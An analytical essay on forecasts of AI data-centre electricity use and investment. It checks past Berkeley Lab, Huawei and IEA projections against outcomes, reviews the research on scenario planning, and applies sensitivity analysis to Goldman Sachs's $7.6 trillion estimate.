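The IEA left its projection for 2030 unchanged even though it expects the largest technology companies to spend 75% more in 2026. It explains that more spending cannot quickly relieve supply shortages. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), lists the bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, with delays that run to years. The agency sees more room for a surprise after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

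Converting capacity into annual electricity use allows a rough comparison of the forecasts. Gartner's figures for 2026 are 132 gigawatts and 565 terawatt-hours, which implies that data centres draw about 49% of their stated capacity on average. At that rate, McKinsey's middle case would use about 940 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost exactly the IEA's figure. The match is partly luck, because McKinsey's capacity for 2025 converts to only about 350 terawatt-hours, while the IEA counted 485. Gartner's 290 gigawatts would use about 1,240 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA's Base Case for 2035. The firms may define capacity differently, so these conversions could easily be off by a fifth.

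### A range without probabilities

McKinsey gives no probabilities for its three cases, so it claims only that each could happen and that each cost follows from the number of gigawatts. It does not claim that the result will probably fall between 78 and 205 gigawatts, or that the middle case is the most likely. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, where they say the spread in a chart of US forecasts is not "a statistical confidence interval".

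The width of a range depends heavily on how the scenarios are built. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that six companies will expand their sites by 15%, 25% or 35% a year. Its results for 2030 run from 239 to 295 terawatt-hours, a difference of 23%, while McKinsey's top case is 2.6 times its bottom one. The paper's range is narrower because its assumptions vary less, so it isn't evidence that the future is more certain.

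Many decisions need probabilities anyway. For example, the stocking rule that helps explain Anthropic's cautious buying requires a percentile, and none of McKinsey's cases has one. Readers can assign their own probabilities to the cases, but the expected values then depend on their choice. Probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% give an average of 133 gigawatts and $5.5 trillion. Changing them to 10%, 40% and 50% raises the average to 160 gigawatts and $6.4 trillion, with no change to the cases themselves.

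Forecasters who avoid numerical probabilities often use verbal ones. The IEA's update describes bottlenecks as "reducing the likelihood of more aggressive near-term scenarios", but doesn't estimate that likelihood. *Powering AI*, McKinsey's July 2026 set of three US scenarios to 2035, goes further and calls the path to 2030 "relatively certain" in all three, with data centres needing 121 gigawatts for their computers. It bases this on the projects companies had already announced, the grid connections they had secured and the spending plans they had published.

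That confidence seems excessive. BloombergNEF (2026), an energy research firm, forecast a similar 118 gigawatts in the same month, but it too relied on announced projects. It made a second forecast from expected chip deliveries, and Utility Dive reports that the two differ by 42 gigawatts for 2030, which is more than a third.

### Experiments on scenario exercises

Companies put a lot of work into scenarios, but researchers have rarely tested whether scenarios help. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi called evidence on how they affect executives' judgement "almost nonexistent" and noted that the few experiments reached conflicting conclusions (*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016).

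One of the earliest tests of scenario methods is in Schoemaker's 1993 paper *Multiple Scenario Development*. Two experiments looked at 90% confidence ranges, where someone gives a low and a high figure and is 90% sure the truth lies between them. Most people make these ranges too narrow, and working with scenarios led them to widen theirs. Two more experiments tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with each other.

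Schoemaker argues that scenarios counter overconfidence by using another bias. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. If a story has five independent steps, each 80% likely, the whole story is only 33% likely. Someone who overestimates the probability of a detailed story about an unusual future will take that future more seriously, and so become less overconfident about the usual one.

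The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the same bias harmed experts' forecasts. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts estimated the probabilities of different futures for countries such as Canada, then imagined in detail how each could come about. They raised their estimates for one future after another, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The flexible thinkers, who were normally the better forecasters, inflated their estimates most.

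Both results can be right, because scenarios may help a manager who is sure that AI spending will keep doubling but harm an analyst who already takes several outcomes seriously. The analyst can reduce that harm by giving the scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested the effect on decisions rather than on probability estimates, using 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The sample is a good size, but the students had no budget at stake, and nobody can observe how their decisions would have turned out.

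*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with experienced professionals. The companies and agencies involved planned to use the results for real transport infrastructure. Two to six days before a workshop, and before seeing any of the four scenarios, each participant judged whether to invest in various parts of the network. The researchers compared these answers with their judgements after the scenario work.

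Overall, the experts became neither more nor less confident, contrary to earlier findings. But Phadnis and colleagues found that the experts came to favour an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and turned against it if it was not. They also tended to switch to more flexible choices, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review article. Flexibility is often sensible when the future is uncertain, but the experiments could not show that the new choices were better, because most of this infrastructure lasts for decades.

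The finding implies that whoever picks the scenarios has a lot of influence. All three of McKinsey's scenarios include at least $3.7 trillion of AI investment in data centres, so on this evidence, executives who work through them would probably become keener to build.

### Preparing and predicting

Scenario planners often argue that a set of scenarios succeeds if managers learn something or choose a sturdier strategy, even if none of its futures happens. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, describe scenarios as "wind tunnels" in which an organisation tests whether its strategy would survive.

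This is a fair defence of private exercises like the power company's, where the deposit makes sense in several futures and nobody needs to know which is coming. But it replaces one test with another that the method has barely passed. *Scenario thinking*, a history of the field, challenges the method's usefulness for strategy. Even McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* warns that anchoring, overconfidence and neglect of unlikely events can spoil scenario exercises, which are meant to correct these biases.

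The defence works less well for published sets, because readers use them as forecasts. MUFG put McKinsey's middle case under a heading that AI-driven capital spending would reach $5 trillion by 2030, without making the claim conditional. McKinsey encouraged this by using the same case for its own headline figures. Anyone who quotes one case as the expected future has made a prediction, and others can fairly check it against what happens.

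Scenarios used to test a strategy need to cover the conditions it may face. A strategy that works in McKinsey's three scenarios, at 78, 125 and 205 gigawatts, may still fail at 40 or 300, so the planner needs some idea of how low or high demand could go. Memory makers, for example, would want to test a new factory against another slump like that of 2023, but McKinsey's set does not include one.

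## Data centre scenarios whose dates have passed

Researchers have published scenarios of data-centre electricity use for about two decades. Some of the target years have passed, so those scenarios can now be checked, unlike the IEA's and McKinsey's for 2030. Many scenarios of electricity use start from the number of servers that companies will buy, so checking them also indirectly tests hardware forecasts.

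### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built its forecasts on much the same model since 2007. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, set out the equations. The model first counts the servers in use:

Servers in use = last year's servers + new shipments − retirements

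Retirements are the shipments from one server lifetime ago, which is about five years for servers with accelerators. For an ordinary server, the model then estimates average power:

Average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Finally, it converts power into electricity used in a year:

Electricity = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 2.0, cooling and power losses take as much electricity as the equipment. The full model also includes storage and network devices.

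Suppose a country has 10 million servers that draw 240 watts when idle and 400 watts at full load, and they are busy 10% of the time. Each averages 256 watts, and with a PUE of 2.0 they use 45 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. If their owners move the same work onto half as many servers, each is busy 20% of the time and averages 272 watts. Total use falls to 24 TWh. A forecaster who expects the work to grow but misses this consolidation will overestimate both server sales and electricity use.

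The test is fair in that the laboratory takes its shipment forecasts from IDC, so an error in expected server sales directly affects the result. It is imperfect because nobody meters every data centre, so the "actual" figures come from similar models, often with IDC's data and some of the same authors. Later editions also revise these figures. Electricity figures also don't measure what buyers paid for their chips.

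### The 2007 report to Congress

Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, estimated that US data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. They gave five scenarios running to 2011.

| Scenario | Main assumptions for 2011 | 2010, TWh | 2011, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trends | Growth of 2000–2006 continues, PUE stays at 2.0 | 109 | 125 |
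| Current efficiency trends | 15% of new ordinary servers are efficient models, PUE falls to 1.9 | 96 | 107 |
| Improved operation | Power-saving features switched on wherever possible, PUE falls to 1.7 | 76 | 84 |
| Best practice | One server replaces two in most places, PUE falls to 1.5 in larger sites | 47 | 48 |
| State of the art | One server replaces five in most places, PUE falls to 1.4 in the largest sites | 34 | 34 |

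The baseline, the current-trends scenario, implied a need for about ten more power plants by 2011. The three lower scenarios showed how much electricity better practices could save, and Brown and colleagues said that these lower scenarios were not predictions.

Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2007 forecast, checked it against electricity use in 2010, a year before its final date. *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011) estimates that US data centres used between 67 and 86 TWh that year. The higher figure assumes that electricity use per server kept growing as it had before 2005, and the lower one assumes that it stopped growing. The baseline was 96 TWh, so the outcome ratio is between 0.7 and 0.9.

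The midpoint of Koomey's range is 76 TWh, the same as the improved-operation scenario, but Koomey calls the match a coincidence. That scenario assumed that companies would run their data centres better, but average PUE was still between about 1.83 and 1.92. The larger difference was in the number of servers. In 2007 IDC had expected the United States to have 15.4 million ordinary "volume" servers in 2010, but it had about 11.5 million.

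Koomey's reconstruction of 2007 expectations puts data centre electricity use in 2010 at 108 TWh. Correcting only the number of servers lowers this to about 89 TWh. Lower PUE and slower growth in power per server account for the remaining 4 to 22 TWh of the error. Koomey concludes that the lower server count mattered most. It explains about 60% of the error at the midpoint of that range, but slightly less than half if the remainder was 22 TWh.

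Companies bought fewer servers partly because of the 2008 financial crisis and partly because of virtualisation, software that lets one machine do the work of several. IDC had expected virtualisation to reduce demand and had already cut its forecast for growth to 2010 in worldwide shipments of the most common servers from 61% to 39%, but actual growth was lower still. Since virtualisation is itself an efficiency measure, it is hard to say how much of the miss was due to the recession.

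### The 2016 report

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. These figures imply about 68 TWh for 2011, the target year of the 2007 scenarios, which would lower the outcome ratio for that baseline to 0.63.

The forecast for 2020 was 73 TWh, another 4% increase. It assumed that server shipments would keep growing by 3% a year and that companies would keep moving work from their own server rooms to very large cloud data centres, which need fewer machines for the same work. The alternative scenarios assumed better management, wider use of the best technology, a faster move to large sites, or combinations of these, and lowered the 2020 total by up to 33 TWh, to about 40 TWh.

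Every alternative scenario was therefore below the baseline. The only line above it was a counterfactual in which the industry stopped improving its efficiency in 2010, which was already known to be false by 2016. No scenario assumed much higher demand for computing.

*2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that data centres used 76 TWh in 2018, already more than the forecast for 2020, and 176 TWh in 2023. That is average growth of 18% a year, which would put 2020 at about 106 TWh. Growth was speeding up, so the true figure is probably lower. At the 2014–2018 growth rate of 7% a year, it would be 87 TWh. The ratio of outcome to forecast is therefore roughly 1.2 to 1.45.

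The forecast's starting figure was too high, which hid part of the error in its growth rate, as also happened with the AI 2027 compute forecast. Berkeley Lab (2025) now puts use in 2014 at 58 TWh, not 70. From that lower start, the forecast 4% growth to 2020 would have given about 60 TWh, and the ratio would have been between 1.4 and 1.75.

In 2024 Shehabi and colleagues attributed the renewed growth to an increase in the number of servers and to the spread of servers with GPUs, which draw far more power than ordinary ones. Accelerators are clearly the main reason for the surge since then, but they may explain less of the forecast error for 2020. The laboratory now estimates that there were 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost all of them conventional, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators. The number without accelerators therefore grew by more than 60%. A 2016 forecast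 that included the GPU boom but kept the 3% growth in shipments might still have been too low.

### A worldwide forecast based on data traffic

In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, two researchers at Huawei, published *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. They projected data traffic, rather than counting servers, and multiplied it by the electricity needed per unit of traffic, which they expected to fall. They projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,100 TWh in 2030 in the best case, 3,000 TWh in the expected case and 7,900 TWh in the worst case.

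Those cases run to 2030, so only their progress can be checked. Koomey reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that data centres worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018. Growth at a steady rate from 2010 towards each of the three totals would have brought use to about 390, 580 or 850 TWh by 2018. Actual use was about half the best-case figure and 35% of the expected one. Steady growth is only a rough reconstruction, and a case in which most of the growth came late would be closer to the actual figure.

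Traffic was a poor guide to electricity use because efficiency improved so fast. Between 2010 and 2018, data-centre traffic grew 11-fold and the number of computing jobs more than sixfold, but the number of physical servers rose only 30% and electricity use just 6%. Forecasts that tie electricity use to the growth of the internet had failed before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that information technology would take half of US electricity within ten years. Koomey puts data centres' share in 2010 at about 2%. The claim covered all computing equipment, but it was still many times too high.

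The 205 TWh estimate is also uncertain. Subtracting the laboratory's US estimates, about 60 TWh in 2010 and 76 TWh in 2018, from the world totals leaves 134 TWh for the rest of the world in 2010 and 129 TWh in 2018. It seems unlikely that data centres outside the United States used less electricity after eight years of expansion, so at least one of the estimates is probably inaccurate. But the world total would have to be nearly twice as high to reach even the best case.

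Andrae and Edler's best case may yet come true. The IEA now projects 950 TWh for 2030, and Gartner forecasts more than 1,100. If the total does reach that level, it will be because companies bought accelerators, which had little to do with Andrae and Edler's reasoning about traffic.

### The IEA's range for 2026

The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, estimated that data centres and cryptocurrencies together used 460 TWh in 2022. It gave a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh. The IEA's later estimates exclude cryptocurrencies, so comparing them with these figures requires an adjustment.

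The IEA estimates that data centres alone used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Another year of growth at that rate would bring them to about 567 TWh in 2026, and Gartner forecasts 565 TWh. The IEA had estimated that cryptocurrencies used about 110 TWh in 2022. If they use the same amount in 2026, the total will be around 675 TWh, which is inside the range but only 0.84 times the base case of 800 TWh. For the total to reach the base case, cryptocurrencies would have to use more than twice as much as in 2022.

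The IEA seems to have expected too much electricity use, even though it made its forecast more than a year after ChatGPT appeared and knew about accelerators. WSTS and others expected far too little chip revenue in the same period, so recent forecasts appear to have erred in both directions. Chip revenue can grow faster than electricity use because higher memory prices raise revenue without using any electricity, and chips that companies have bought but not installed don't use any.

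Fewer chips may also have been in use than people thought. Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates of recent US electricity use mainly because the reported number of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 was revised down. They also now think servers running trained AI models are less busy than they had assumed.

### How the ranges did

| Forecast | Year checked | Range, TWh | Baseline, TWh | Later estimate, TWh | Outcome ratio | Inside the range? |
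|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US report, 2007 | 2010 | 34–109 | 96 | 67–86 | 0.7–0.9 | Yes, but below both no-new-policy cases |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015 | 2018 (steady growth assumed) | 390–850 | 580 | 205 | 0.35 | No, below |
| US report, 2016 | 2020 | 40–73 | 73 | 87–106 (interpolated) | 1.2–1.45 | No, above |
| IEA, January 2024 | 2026 (provisional) | 620–1,050 | 800 | About 675 | 0.84 | Probably |

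The 2007 forecast deserves little credit for a range that contained the outcome. The top of that range was more than three times the bottom, and the lower scenarios described savings that the authors hoped to encourage. Someone who planned power plants using the two scenarios without new efficiency measures would have built too many.

Three of the four outcomes were below the baseline, but this is weak evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate demand. Four fair coins land with at least three the same way up 62.5% of the time. The forecasts are also not independent, since the same efficiency improvements helped make the estimates in both the 2007 report and Andrae and Edler too high. Berkeley Lab's forecasts missed in both directions, with much the same method and several of the same authors, which a consistent bias towards high or low numbers would not produce.

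The laboratory's forecasts do share a tendency to continue whatever growth came just before.

| Berkeley Lab report | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth forecast | Yearly growth that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Over 12% (2000–2006) | 12% (2006–2010) | 2–9% |
| 2016 | 1% (2010–2014) | 0.7% (2014–2020) | 7–11% |
| 2024 | 18% (2018–2023) | 13–27% (2023–2028) | 14% in the first year |

On this reading, whether each forecast was too high or too low depended mostly on which unexpected changes followed it. One was too high because a recession and virtualisation followed a boom, while the other was too low because more servers and accelerators were added after a quiet period. Two completed forecasts are little evidence for any pattern, but forecasters could easily guard against this one by including a scenario in which recent growth stops or doubles.

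The purpose of the early reports probably mattered as well. The Environmental Protection Agency, which commissioned the 2007 study, wanted companies to save electricity, and Koomey dates the industry's serious interest in efficiency to the agency's 2006 meetings. A forecast meant as a warning can turn out too high because people act on it. That would explain some of the slower growth in power per server, but not the effects of the financial crisis.

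### What would count as a miss in 2028

The 2024 report gives a range of 325 to 580 TWh for US data centres' electricity use in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's total. If data centres use half of their power capacity on average, they would need 74 to 132 gigawatts of capacity. The range comes from varying the number of GPUs shipped, how heavily they are used, and the type and efficiency of cooling. The low end combines the lowest values of all these inputs, and the high end combines the highest.

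The inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so a result outside the range would be a serious failure and one inside it only a modest success. The report had no central case, but the laboratory's June 2026 update has one of 464 TWh, close to the middle of the older range.

The update also puts use in 2024 at 192 TWh, 14% more than in 2023. From there, use would have to grow by 14.1% a year to reach the bottom of the range and by 32% a year to exceed the top. If it keeps growing at the 2024 rate, it will reach 324 TWh, just below the bottom of the range.

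The laboratory expects growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to about 302 TWh. If that is right, the 2028 total would fall below the scenarios only if growth dropped below 4% a year in 2027 and 2028. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 will therefore provide much of the evidence on the scenarios' accuracy before 2028 begins.

How far ahead such a model can forecast is uncertain. In the slides *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) says that forecasts for three or four years ahead can be based on chip orders and buildings under construction. The 2026 update, with Smith as lead author, more cautiously puts the horizon for orders at six months to two years. By that measure, most of the chips that will determine electricity use in 2028 had not been ordered when the range was published.

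The update leaves out technological breakthroughs, sudden changes in the market and shortages of grid power, for lack of data to estimate them. This is understandable, but a recession and a new kind of hardware spoiled the two earlier forecasts. Even the low end of the 2028 range assumes growth of 13% a year, nearly twice the rate of 2014–2018.

A near miss will be hard to judge because the laboratory revises its past figures. It lowered its figure for 2014 by 17% between the 2016 and 2024 reports, and a revision of that size could move a result of 310 or 600 TWh back inside the range. A total of 250 or 700 TWh would be a clear miss.

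Electricity use near the middle of the range would not prove the hardware forecast right either. IDC has cut its forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half, partly because it changed how it counts chips. The new chips are larger and draw more power, so the laboratory's electricity forecast for 2028 is still in the middle of the old range. A chipmaker that planned production from the older shipment figures could have made up to twice as many chips as it needed, even if the electricity forecast was exactly right.

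## Finding which assumptions matter most

Berkeley Lab's range for 2028 comes from varying several inputs at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. If a utility wants to narrow the range, sensitivity analysis can help it decide whether to research chip shipments or cooling systems first.

### One input at a time

In the simplest method, the forecaster changes one input at a time to a low value and then a high one, keeping the others at their baseline values, and records the output. The forecaster then ranks the inputs by how much they change the output. Analysts often draw this ranking as a tornado plot, a bar chart with the widest bar at the top.

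The ranking of assumptions depends on the range the forecaster tests for each one. An input tested at plus or minus 50% will usually outrank one tested at plus or minus 5%. A fairer comparison tests all inputs at values that would be equally surprising, such as each input's 10th and 90th percentiles. Using the same percentage for every input doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters know some inputs much better than others.

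The method also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose only packaging and memory limit the number of accelerators made. The baseline supply of each is enough for 1 million accelerators, but either could be enough for half a million more or fewer.

| Packaging, millions | Memory, millions | Accelerators made, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 (baseline) |
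| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Raising packaging and memory supplies together increases output by half. A one-at-a-time test misses this because it covers every row except the last, and its results suggest that extra packaging and extra memory are each useless and that output can never exceed 1 million.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains that changing one input at a time is adequate only for linear models, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Most hardware models are not linear, because they multiply their inputs or take the smallest. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore combinations of inputs properly.

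Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to show how little of a model's input space is tested by changing one input at a time. If a model has ten inputs, their possible values form a ten-dimensional cube with the baseline at its centre. One-at-a-time tests stay within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, which fills only 0.25% of its volume. This comparison probably overstates the method's weakness, because it treats a future in which all ten inputs are extreme as just as likely as one close to the baseline. But a planner worried about several things going wrong at once does need to test combinations of extreme values.

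### Varying the inputs together

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo analysis, tests combinations of assumptions. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, then draws a value for each one and runs the model, repeating these last two steps thousands of times. The results form a distribution of possible outputs. Epoch AI used this method for its estimates of chip components.

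The draws have to reflect any links between the inputs. If chip prices and chip sales tend to rise together, drawing them independently will produce too few very high and very low revenues.

Sampling shows how uncertain a forecast is, but the forecaster still has to work out which inputs are responsible. Variance-based analysis does this by dividing up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. For an input X and an output Y, the first-order index is:

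S = Var(average Y for each value of X) ÷ Var(Y)

An input's first-order sensitivity index is the share of the forecast's variance that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning the input's true value, provided that the inputs are independent.

In the packaging example, suppose each supply is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 million, independently of the other. The four equally likely outputs are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 million, with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875. Output is always 0.5 million when packaging is low and averages 1.0 million when packaging is high. Those two averages have a variance of 0.0625, so the index for packaging is 0.0625 ÷ 0.1875, or one-third. The index for memory is the same, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction.

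A second measure, the total-effect index, adds an input's interactions with other inputs to its own effect. In this example, it is two-thirds for each supply. A forecaster deciding what to research would look for inputs with a high first-order index. Before ignoring an input, the forecaster should check that its total-effect index is low, because some inputs matter only in combination with others.

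Some modellers may avoid these methods because they dislike the results. Saltelli and colleagues note that varying every input across its realistic range can produce an inconveniently wide range of outputs, which tempts modellers to narrow the inputs until the output looks useful.

### Rebuilding Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, April 2026), from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, tests the assumptions behind estimates of AI investment. Its baseline is $7.6 trillion of spending worldwide from 2026 to 2031: $5.1 trillion on accelerators and the servers around them, $2.1 trillion on data centres and $0.4 trillion on power supply.

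The starting point is analysts' estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment, which puts the total for 2026 at $494 billion. They also assume that an accelerator costs $80,500 with its share of the server and draws 3,000 watts, that a data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, and that 15% of the space needed already exists. Those assumptions are enough to rebuild the data-centre figure for 2026:

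Accelerators = $494 billion ÷ $80,500 = 6.14 million

Power drawn = 6.14 million × 3,000 watts = 18.4 gigawatts

New space = 18.4 gigawatts × 85% = 15.6 gigawatts

Data-centre cost = 15.6 gigawatts × $15 million per megawatt = $235 billion

The published figure is $232 billion, about 1% lower. The baseline notes also list a PUE of 1.2, which adds 20% for cooling and other overheads. Including it gives $282 billion, so Lee and Greenbaum seem to have left it out of this step. They may have done so deliberately, because builders often quote costs per megawatt of computing equipment, with the cooling plant included in the price.

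The power supply estimate appears to omit the overhead as well. At the assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, 15.6 gigawatts costs $39 billion, which is exactly the published figure. This omission is harder to justify, since power stations have to power the cooling too, but correcting it would add only about $70 billion over the six years.

Lee and Greenbaum then vary the construction cost from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt. Across that range, spending on data centres over the six years rises from $1.57 trillion to $2.72 trillion, or by $143 billion for each extra $1 million. The $7.6 trillion total changes by 7.5% in either direction, to $7.0 trillion or $8.2 trillion.

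Lee and Greenbaum's range is symmetrical, but their evidence suggests that costs are more likely to be above the baseline than below it. They write that next-generation AI data centres increasingly cost $15–20 million per megawatt, and their baseline is $15 million. At $20 million, the total would be $8.3 trillion.

### How long chips last

Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of AI chips "the single most influential variable" in the scale of investment. If chips wear out or become obsolete sooner, owners have to replace them sooner. But in the table accompanying this claim, chip life changes depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a chip's cost over its life, and not purchases, which stay at $5.1 trillion whether chips last three years or seven.

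Depreciation affects a company's reported profits, but a chipmaker needs to know what the company will buy. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates the question of whether a company spreads the cost of its chips too slowly from whether it spends enough to maintain its capacity. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds that the asset lives hyperscalers assume are not unreasonable, but warns that accounting rules can make depreciation a poor guide to future capital spending.

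A replacement model would let purchases change. If chips last L years, then:

Purchases = chips added for growth + chips bought L years earlier

The table below applies this to the baseline, ignoring chips bought before 2026. It treats the published purchases as growth and adds the cost of replacing chips retired by 2031. One column assumes that replacing computing capacity costs as much as the original purchase. The other uses Epoch AI's estimate that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year.

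| Chip life | Depreciation published, 2026–2031 | Extra purchases, constant cost | Extra purchases, falling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.99 trillion | $1.96 trillion | $0.59 trillion |
| 4 years | $3.48 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $0.23 trillion |
| 5 years | $3.02 trillion | $0.49 trillion | $0.07 trillion |
| 6 years | $2.60 trillion | None | None |
| 7 years | $2.23 trillion | None | None |

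If cost stays constant, shortening chip life from six years to three adds $1.96 trillion, more than the $1.15 trillion difference between the cheapest and most expensive data centres. If cost falls, it adds $0.59 trillion, about half the data-centre difference. Whether chip life matters most therefore depends on how fast chips improve, an interaction that a test of chip life alone would not reveal.

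The falling-cost column is probably more accurate. Owners who replace old accelerators one for one pay full price, but they also get much more computing, which meets some of the growth already included in the baseline spending. Even so, the claim in *Tracking Trillions* that replacement assumptions can shift spending by "hundreds of billions of dollars" is about right for accelerator lives of three or four years, although the published table doesn't demonstrate it.

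If purchases were fixed, shorter chip lives would instead leave fewer chips in use. In the baseline, buyers purchase about 63 million accelerators by the end of 2031. All of them would still be in use then if they lasted six years, but only 39 million would be if they lasted three.

### Wear, obsolescence and replacement demand

Estimates of how long accelerators last range from one year to about ten. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect who thought that heavy use wears chips out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the claim to a single post from 2024 and points to records from working machines. Operators of one cluster replaced six of about 1,050 cards, with annual rates of 0.36% for Nvidia's older A100 and 0.82% for the H100. The H100 figure covers only 146 days, so it is weak evidence of how the cards hold up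 as they age.

The operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay use GPUs intensively for five to six years and then more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). A public research centre may be slower to replace working machines than a company competing for customers.

A chip can also become uneconomic while it still works. Hyperscalers depreciate their hardware over five or six years, but an analyst named Brightman, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that the hardware stops earning enough to cover its costs much sooner. Rental prices suggest otherwise so far. Zeoli reports that A100s, launched in 2020, rent for $1.02–1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run, so their owners have good reason to keep them. Lee and Greenbaum caution that the current shortage may be holding up these prices.

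The running cost also leaves out the value of the power connection. The research firm Alpine Macro, cited by Fortune (2025), argues that owners can often serve models with a larger number of old chips instead of the latest ones. That works only if they have spare power. In a full data centre, an old chip uses electricity that could earn more running a new one, so a power shortage may lead owners to retire chips sooner, even when a chip shortage gives them reason to keep them.

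Recent sales show little about how long chips last because so few accelerators are old. If purchases grow by a factor of g each year and chips last L years, replacements make up a share g^(−L) of purchases. With growth of 50% a year, that share is 9% for a six-year life and 30% for a three-year life. Compute spending in the Goldman Sachs baseline grows by about 18% a year, which would eventually raise those shares to 37% and 61%.

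*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that a permanent rise in demand for computing brings sustained replacement spending, not a temporary spike. This is true in the long run, but a chipmaker's sales would still fall sharply if growth stopped suddenly. After years of 50% annual growth, the chips due for retirement next year come from a time when purchases were much smaller. If owners only replaced those chips, sales would fall by 87% with a six-year chip life and by 56% with a three-year life.

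### What the tests leave out

The Goldman Sachs baseline multiplies everything by the estimate of Nvidia's revenue, which Lee and Greenbaum never vary. The table below shows the effect of changing several inputs one at a time in the rebuilt model. The range for construction cost comes from Lee and Greenbaum, and the other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Range tested | Six-year total, $ trillion | Difference |
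|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of compute spending | 85% to 65% | 6.7 to 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia's revenue | 10% lower to 10% higher | 6.8 to 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Data-centre construction | $11 million to $19 million per megawatt | 7.0 to 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Power drawn per accelerator | 2,400 to 3,600 watts | 7.1 to 8.1 | 1.0 |
| New power supply | $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt | 7.5 to 7.7 | 0.1 |

Nvidia's share matters because the model uses it to scale up from Nvidia's revenue to the whole market. If Nvidia's revenue matches the estimate but its share is 65% instead of 75%, total spending on AI infrastructure must be 15% higher.

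Suppose instead that Nvidia's revenue is equally likely to be 20% below or above the estimate, and that construction is equally likely to cost $11 million or $19 million per megawatt. Revenue then accounts for 87% of the variance, construction for 12% and their interaction for less than 1%. Because the interaction is so small, testing these two inputs one at a time would have worked well. The more serious flaw in *Tracking Trillions* is that it tests only construction costs, which matter less than revenue.

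Any errors in the analysts' estimates also carry over into the baseline. For 2026 it implies that Nvidia's data-centre revenue will be about $370 billion. Nvidia's results so far and its forecast for the current quarter point to about $393 billion for the fiscal year, assuming that data centres bring in 93% of revenue in the quarters without a separate data-centre figure. The baseline's first year is only about 6% too low, but if every year were too low by the same percentage, correcting the error would add around $460 billion to the total.

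Starting from several kinds of data would reduce this dependence. In a separate estimate of AI investment, Goldman Sachs' economists checked their results against government statistics and the gross profits of companies exposed to the AI build-out. They still relied on some assumptions that are hard to verify.

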